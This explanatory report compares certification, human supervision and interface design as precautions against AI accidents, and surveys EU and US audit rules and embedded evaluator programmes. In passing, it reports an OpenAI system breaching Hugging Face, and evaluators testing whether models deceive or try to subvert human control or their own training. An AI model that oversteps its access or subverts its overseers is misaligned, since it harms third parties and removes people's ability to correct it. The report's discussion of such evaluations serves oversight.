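# Precautions against AI accidents: third-party certification, human supervision and interface design compared

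## What is a precaution against AI accidents, and how can unlike precautions be compared?

A precaution against AI accidents is a step that takes resources and is taken in advance to lower the probability or size of unintended harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system might cause. An organisation that uses such a system can rely on third-party certification, in which a body independent of the system's maker and user states that the system, or the organisation behind it, meets a given requirement. It can also use human supervision, giving people the duty and the power to watch the system and to correct, override or stop it (laws usually say "human oversight"). Or it can improve the human–machine interface, which is the set of displays, alarms, prompts and controls those people use, so that they make fewer mistakes.

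A hospital might use an AI system to read letters from family doctors and sort the referrals into urgent and non-urgent. Occasionally the system would mark an early cancer as non-urgent, and the patient would wait four months instead of two weeks. Before buying the system, the hospital could require an outside laboratory to measure the system's errors. It could have a nurse review every decision. It could also change the nurse's screen so that the letter's sentence about unexplained weight loss appears next to the system's classification, and nobody can close a case without opening the letter.

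In practice the measures overlap. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) lists human oversight among the things a certifier should look for, and quotes the European Union's AI Act, which ties oversight to "appropriate human-machine interface tools". A certificate, a staffing rota and a screen layout have no obvious common unit, but the economics of accident law offers one.

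### What counts as an accident

An accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system's error, a person's error in using it, or both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly separates accidents from misuse, where people cause harm on purpose, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls accidents "mistakes" and adds a category, structural risks, for harms that arise from many people, organisations or systems together, with no single one at fault. It focuses on misuse and misalignment, which it rates as much more likely than mistakes to cause severe harm.

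That ranking concerns severe harm. Accidents may well make up most everyday failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in only 8. The sample is small and old, and it includes only reported incidents.

Larger counts exist, but they include more than accidents. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or damaged property, whether or not anyone intended it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. At least one of these involved hackers who exploited a company's AI system, so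 the total is not an estimate of the number of accidents.

In *Unity in tort, contract, and property*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter broadened the term "precaution" to cover any action that reduces harm, whoever takes it. Victims can therefore take precautions too. For example, a patient who telephones the hospital when no appointment arrives may undo the system's error.

### The Hand test

The best-known rule for deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost comes from a case about a barge left unsupervised. In January 1944, a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when a group of six broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge below the waterline. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant, called a bargee, had left twenty-one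 hours before the barges came loose.

Should the barge's owner bear part of the loss because he was away? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

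Hand did not think that the bargee could have kept the barge at the pier, since the tug's crew would have ignored his protests. But the bargee could have called for help, which would have limited the damage. Hand also considered the burden on the bargee ("the barge must not be the bargee's prison") and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner bore a third of the sinking damages.

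*The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, by Feldman and Kim, points out that economists now use a somewhat different test from the one Hand applied. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, states the formula as a comparison between the burden of a precaution and the expected harm that the precaution would have eliminated. If a precaution removes only part of a risk, its burden should not be compared with the whole risk.

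*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* illustrates the difference with a law-school problem. A railroad's coal-fired trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a crop fire that costs $200,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Electrifying the track would prevent the fires but cost $200,000 a year. Spark arresters cost $35,000 a year and cut the chance of fire to 30%, which saves $40,000. Only the spark arresters pass the test, even though three fifths of the expected fires would still occur, because electrification costs twice what it saves.

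B has to include everything lost by taking the precaution, and the purchase price may be only a small part of that. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) discusses a 1940 New Hampshire case over an injury from a burst of noise on a telephone line. The plaintiff argued that the power company should have installed mesh baskets. The court rejected this argument because the baskets would have kept broken power lines live above the street, putting pedestrians at risk of electrocution. Similarly, in hospital referrals, a nurse who wrongly moves a patient with a sore knee into the urgent queue takes that appointment from somebody else.

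Lawyers have begun to apply the formula to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats B as the cost of safeguards such as content filters and human-in-the-loop oversight, and suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply P and L, which courts otherwise have to guess. But a system that misreads a letter will probably also misjudge the chance that it has misread it.

### Care and the level of activity

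Hand's test covers how carefully someone does something, but not how much of it they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, made this distinction central to the economics of accidents and illustrated it with driving. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care owes nothing for those accidents, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding whether to go for a drive, and he drives too much. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not he was at fault, so the driver also considers the expected accident costs of each extra mile and drives less.

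For businesses, the effect works through prices. If taxi firms can avoid liability by taking due care, their fares don't include the cost of harm to pedestrians, so passengers take too many rides. Strict liability adds that cost to the fare, which reduces demand.

Strict liability also falls short when victims can affect the risk. Drivers drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much because they need only take due care to be compensated. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both groups to travel the right amount, since each side would have to bear the entire loss. His idealised model assumes that courts judge care without error, lawsuits cost nothing and nobody is averse to risk.

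The hospital's level of activity is the number of referrals that go through the system. If the hospital tests, supervises and designs the system with great care but then extends it from one department to ten, each decision is as safe as before, but there are ten times as many accidents. Certification, supervision and interface design all mainly affect care. Keeping the AI system away from referrals where an error would do grave harm reduces activity, and this is also a precaution in Cooter's sense.

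### A simple model of expected harm

Both ideas fit in one line:

Expected yearly harm = N × e × (1 − d) × H

N is the number of decisions the AI system makes in a year. The error rate, e, is the share of those decisions that are wrong when they reach the supervisor. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the supervisor notices and corrects in time. H is the average harm from an error that gets through.

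Suppose that the hospital system serves a whole region and makes 1,000,000 decisions a year (N) with an error rate of 0.1% (e), which gives 1,000 errors. If the nurses catch 60% of them (d), 400 remain. Testing lowers e if it exposes faults that the maker then repairs, or reduces N to zero if it keeps a bad system off the market. Supervision makes d greater than zero, and interface design raises it further. The table varies one figure at a time, and all the numbers are invented.

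| Situation | N | e | d | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 400 |
| No supervision | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Testing leads to repairs that halve the error rate | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 60% | 200 |
| A better screen raises the catch rate | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 200 |
| The hospital doubles its use of the system | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 800 |

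Halving the error rate and raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% prevent the same number of uncaught errors here, so the choice between them depends on cost. If an uncaught error does $5,000 of harm on average, either improvement is worth up to $1 million a year under the Hand test.

The formula leaves out false alarms, the correct decisions that a supervisor wrongly rejects or interrupts. Their cost can outweigh the savings from supervision. Of the million decisions, 999,000 are right. If the nurses wrongly overturn 1% of these, they produce 9,990 false alarms against 600 catches. At $5,000 each, the catches save $3 million. If the nurses' pay comes to $1 million, supervision costs more than it saves once a false alarm costs more than about $200. This is why *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, counts oversight as effective only if it also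 reduces the risks that human intervention introduces. An interface that reduces false alarms may therefore be worth having even if it leaves d unchanged.

*Technology & Torts* (De Mot and Depoorter, 2010) presents a model with almost the same form. It multiplies the number of critical moments, the chance that a person forgets the precaution, the chance that harm follows, and the size of the harm. De Mot and Depoorter use it to assess how much reliability is worth paying for. In their example, a nurse must operate a machine properly 500 times a year, and each lapse carries a 2% chance of harm. Four hours of training cost $5,000 and make her 99% reliable, while twenty hours cost $25,000 and make her perfectly reliable. If each use costs $100 and harm costs $100,000, the total expected cost is $64,500 with the short course and $75,000 with the long one. (The text puts the harm at $10,000, but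 the calculation uses $100,000; the short course is cheaper overall either way.) Some lapses cost less to accept than to prevent, so a sensible hospital may likewise accept a catch rate below 100%.

### What the model leaves out

The machine and the person often fail for the same reason, but multiplying e by (1 − d) treats every error as equally easy to catch. Suppose that in 300 of the 1,000 misfiled referrals the family doctor forgot to mention the decisive symptom. The nurse reads the same letter, so d cannot exceed 70%, however alert she is. A laboratory that tests the system only on complete letters will also miss those cases. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the Swiss cheese model, which safety researchers use to picture this problem. Each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Adding slices helps less if the holes tend to be in the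 same place.

H is an average, so it doesn't show how unequal the harms are. Grady cites an old estimate that a driver makes an error every two miles, has a collision every 61,000 miles and has a fatal accident every 16 million, which is about 30,000 errors per collision and eight million per fatal accident. The harm from misfiled referrals is probably uneven too, since many concern sore knees and a few concern tumours. A nurse who catches 60% of the errors but misses the tumours prevents little of the harm. A yearly average also doesn't show whether harm is irreversible, which the OECD lists as a separate dimension.

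Checking a million referrals at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time nurses. If the hospital employs five, each referral gets thirty seconds, and d will presumably fall. People under pressure may also rely on the machine's answer without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. N and d are therefore linked, although the formula treats them as independent, and a catch rate measured in a quiet trial may not hold during a busy winter.

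### Four questions to put to each measure

In the model, the harm a precaution prevents is the fall in uncaught errors multiplied by the harm each error would have caused. The fall is relative to what would have happened without the precaution, so a certificate prevents no harm if the maker would have built the system just as well without it, however strict the test.

Precautions can be compared by what they cost and who pays. The maker usually pays for certification, in fees and delay, and recovers what it can through the price. The hospital pays for supervision through nurses' wages every year. The maker pays for a better screen, mostly once, but the benefit goes to hospitals and patients, so the maker may have little reason to improve it. Patients are harmed by uncaught errors, and they wait longer because of false alarms.

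Precautions can be compared by whether outsiders can check that they are in place. Shavell illustrates why this matters with restaurants. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning but cannot tell one kitchen from another, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so all restaurants will continue to take too little care. Hospitals comparing AI systems face the same problem unless someone can vouch for a particular product. They cannot rely on makers to disclose failures, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved report fewer than 2% of AI incidents themselves. An outsider can read a certificate and try out a screen, but it is much harder to establish whether a nurse actually reads the letters. Similarly, the bargee of the *Anna C* was supposed to be on board, but he was absent and gave the court a fabricated story about why.

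Precautions also differ in how long they last. In a later article, Grady distinguishes durable precautions, which resemble capital, from nondurable ones, which resemble labour. A fire escape protects people for years after a single purchase. Counting the sponges during surgery protects only that patient, so the team must do it again for the next one. Supervision resembles labour, and it has a million chances a year to lapse. An interface is closer to capital. A certificate is less durable than it looks, because it describes the system as it was on the day of the test, and an update can make it out of date overnight. Durable precautions also need labour to keep them working, such as inspecting the fire escape.

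Organisations deteriorate over time, as equipment does. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedure because the shortcuts are efficient and nothing goes wrong. A good safety record makes staff more complacent. If a hospital has gone two years without a serious misfiling, it may be safer than it was, or its nurses may have stopped opening the letters, and it is impossible to tell which from the record alone.

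## How does an outside body test and certify an AI system?

Certifying an AI system takes roughly the same steps as certifying a lift or a pacemaker. Somebody writes a requirement, and an authority recognises an assessor as competent to judge whether a system meets it. The maker gives the assessor access to the system and its records. The assessor reads the documents, runs tests and, if the results are good enough, issues a certificate for one version of the system and one use. The assessor then returns at intervals to check the system again and can withdraw the certificate.

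Many outside assessments of AI do not lead to a certificate. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in Washington, uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. Some of these end in a published opinion, with no pass mark and no certificate that could later be withdrawn.

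### From requirement to withdrawal

An assessor needs a requirement specific enough that a system can clearly pass or fail it. "The system shall be accurate" is too vague to test. For the hospital's referral system, a usable version might be "the system shall misfile no more than 0.1% of adult referrals written in English". Laws are rarely this specific. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to technical standards.

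Under the AI Act, each EU state has an authority that examines organisations applying to be outside assessors and designates the successful ones as notified bodies. These bodies may carry out conformity assessments, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Although a system's maker pays the notified body's fees, the body may not help to design, market or use the systems it assesses, or sell consultancy that would compromise its independence.

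How much the assessor can find out depends on access. In its analysis of a California bill, *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that anyone can check from the outside whether a calculator adds correctly, but it is nearly impossible to work out from the outputs alone how an admissions algorithm weighs essays against grades. The AI Act gives a notified body the maker's technical documentation and, where relevant, full access to the data used to train and test the system. The body can demand the trained model itself only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient.

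Testing for rare errors takes a lot of cases. If the laboratory runs 3,000 letters through the referral system and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below the required 0.1%. But a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would make at least one mistake in 3,000 letters about 78% of the time, and would fail. A fairer test uses 30,000 letters and allows up to 20 mistakes. The better system then passes about 92% of the time, while a system that errs at exactly 0.1% passes less than 4% of the time. Doctors must first decide the right answer for all 30,000 letters, which takes 500 hours at one minute per letter. If the maker trains the next version on those letters, the laboratory needs new ones.

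Those figures also depend on the test letters resembling the hospital's real post. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and notes that it is hard to foresee how people will use a system once they have it. Assessors therefore also read documents on how the maker chose its data, which risks it considered and what it told customers about the system's limits. Under the AI Act, a notified body that finds the maker's own tests unsatisfactory must run tests itself.

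The certificate identifies the system, gives the assessor's conclusions and sets conditions. If the laboratory tested only adult referrals, the certificate gives the hospital no assurance about the children's clinic. AI Act certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for other high-risk uses. During that time the maker must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and a substantial modification needs a new assessment. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

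Changes to an AI system can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when an assumption stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-moving things such as management periodically, review the system again after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor its behaviour automatically in between. Surveillance under the AI Act is more traditional, with the notified body periodically auditing the maker's quality management and sometimes running further tests.

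If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the maker corrects the fault by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the maker can appeal. The hospital may well go on using the system unless it hears of the withdrawal quickly and has another way to sort its referrals.

### A product, a management system or an auditor

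The word "certified" on a supplier's website can refer to different things. A product certificate covers a particular system, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its work. An auditor may also hold a certificate or licence, which shows that an authority considers it fit to assess others.

The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certifier usually reviews the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation follows its procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit each year.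 A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so a company could hold the certificate and sell a referral system that misfiles 5% of letters, provided it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures in accepting it. However, a product certificate for version 3 does not show how carefully the maker will build version 4, and a well-run organisation is more likely to notice when version 4 goes wrong. Under the AI Act's notified-body procedure for biometric systems, the body assesses both the maker's quality management and the technical documentation of the particular system.

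Recognition of an auditor helps the hospital less directly. It makes a worthless audit less likely, but the hospital still has to find out whether the auditor examined the referral system and what it concluded.

### The European Union: makers assess most high-risk systems themselves

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the maker of an AI system carries out the conformity assessment alone for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

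| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside assessor under EU product law, such as many medical devices | That outside assessor, which adds the AI Act's requirements to its usual checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
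| Other listed uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The maker | 2 December 2027 |

The hospital's referral system would probably need an outside assessor, because software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to a class of medical device that already requires one. A program that ranks job applicants would not need one. Before it goes on sale, its maker checks its own quality management and documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements. If a notified body took part in an assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can tell. When a biometric system for police or immigration authorities needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority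 does it instead of a notified body. Cars and aircraft stay under their own approval laws.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Makers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they follow these standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body.

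CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025. A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation only in October 2025. At that time, the two bodies were aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They chose to write a new quality management standard instead of using ISO/IEC 42001 because the latter focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with the safety and rights of the people a product affects.

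This delay was the main argument for postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A hospital that buys a referral system before then can ask for the certificate that medical-device law requires, but the maker does not yet have to meet the Act's additional requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

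### California: recognising the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. Neither requires anyone to have an AI system tested.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to assess them. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also decide how to suspend or terminate a designation, considering grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations must report on their methods and funding every year. Developers don't have to use these organisations,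 and the agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified product then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft replaced this with a state commission that would write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The signed law contains neither the presumption nor the commission. It makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer that pays for an audit gets evidence but not protection from liability.

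The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, a year after SB 813's deadline. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to give each client a signed report that sets out the audit's scope, results and evidence, remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and anything the auditor could not examine. Auditors must keep their records for ten years. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following those of their own profession.

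Both laws let the company under assessment pay the auditor. SB 813's criteria rule out fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, and bars firms from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can join the client soon after it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between auditor and client, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

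The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the hospital asked a laboratory to measure how often the referral system misfiles letters, and no state law required the measurement, the laboratory would apparently not need to register.

### Other states and the federal government

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory for a small group of companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*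 reports that the law also has rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. In Virginia, a 2026 law directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The Illinois audits build on a disclosure model that California pioneered in its 2025 law, SB 53. Frontier developers write and publish their own safety frameworks and disclose evidence about their risks, while government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as a way of collecting evidence to inform later policy, and note that New York has adopted a similar framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three states' laws nearly identical apart from the Illinois audit. The laws deal mainly with catastrophic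 risks from a few very large developers, so a misfiled cancer referral is outside their main concern, even if the hospital's system runs on one of those developers' models.

The federal government tests some models itself. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement.

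This kind of access helps a buyer, such as a hospital, only if the government publishes what it required of a model and what it found, because otherwise the buyer can't tell which requirements the model met.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier models

Audits of the same company can differ enormously in depth, and the word "audited" alone doesn't tell a reader how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor.

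At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors receive more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and also examine risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

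Auditors take progressively less on trust at AAL-3 and AAL-4. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything material. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the proposal recommends that companies and funders pay for research and pilot audits to make both levels feasible.

The levels rate the thoroughness of the audit, and even a poor system could be audited thoroughly. They would still help a buyer. If an AAL-1 audit found no serious problems, the label would make clear that the company may not have shown the auditor everything. Labels would also discourage companies from advertising a two-week test of one model as an examination of their safety practices. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that sell or conduct assessments, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, so they have an interest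 in the growth of auditing as well as knowledge of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested only the final version of a frontier model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A developer's staff and automated agents may use a model for months before the public does, and a harmful failure can happen during that time. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. In 2026, an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that no test of the final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research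 was seeking to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside the company, on different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots.

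| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control or their own training | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour |
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Limited by an agreed scope | Limited by an agreed scope |
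| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| What the company may hold back | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information; OpenAI may also request a delay | Confidential information; OpenAI may also request a delay |

METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that it can require redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't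 reveal what was redacted, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pass off an embarrassing finding as a trade secret.

OpenAI and each assessor agree the scope of an assessment beforehand. OpenAI had already made its preferences known in September, when it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay can be reasonable, since it keeps others from exploiting a flaw while the company repairs it. An agreed scope restricts assessors more than a delay does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's alignment evaluations, which are tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If Transluce's staff suspected that the real weakness was in how OpenAI restricts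 its agents' permissions, that would fall outside the pilot's stated subject. METR's broader brief at Anthropic leaves more room to follow such a lead.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the company's new programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the weaker commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

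*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research institute GovAI, offers a standard for judging both arrangements. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. It also recommends that assessors cover at least the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the company's models. Pilots of six weeks and four months do not meet the recommendation for continuous assessment, though OpenAI calls them a first phase.

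These evaluators publish findings but cannot fail a model, and the company decides what to do about the findings. Anthropic has called for a law that would go further. The California committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any model that doesn't meet high safety standards. The policy framework published with the essay would give evaluators a developer's unredacted latest risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would leave evaluators largely free to publish their concerns.

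For now, outsiders will have to judge an embedded evaluation partly by what the evaluators can reveal about their working conditions. Apollo Research made it an essential part of its agreement that it may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

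## Does outside testing lower the risk of accidents?

Outside testing can lower the risk of accidents, but how much depends on who pays the tester and what consequences the tested organisation faces after a bad result. The best causal evidence comes from workplace safety and pollution control, where some inspection and audit programmes chose firms at random for closer scrutiny. Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones doesn't show what certification achieved, since the two groups may have differed from the start. There is less evidence on AI, and most of it is correlational.

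### Random inspections and workplace injuries

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had no such inspection. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, employment and the firms' chances of survival did not change detectably.

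In a review under the same title, the US Department of Labor rated this causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew names, so they chose comparison firms by matching them on industry, region and other features. Some of those firms may have been drawn but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion over whom they visited.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to pick workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces, most of them factories, warehouses and nursing homes with injury rates two to four times the national average. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce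 a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces in those years and visited 24% of the others, so the 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

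An inspection cost the government about $3,400. Arnold Ventures' more cautious estimate is that each inspection avoided 0.8 injuries, or $4,250 per injury avoided. The later estimate implies about $1,400. Either figure is probably less than a serious injury costs in treatment and lost wages, so the inspections seem to pass the Hand test, although these figures exclude what employers spent on safety improvements. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

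Unlike most AI certifiers, a safety inspector is a public official who visits workplaces in normal operation and can penalise the employer. A certifier typically examines a product before sale and is paid by the product's maker.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, while the rest kept it (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

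The old system produced very unreliable reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have done all the measurements. When independent engineers measured pollution at the same places, their results showed that 29% of the auditors' readings in plants under the old rules falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors tended to invent figures just under the limit. About 37% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% of the engineers' readings.

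The experiment changed four things for the other plants:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

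False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

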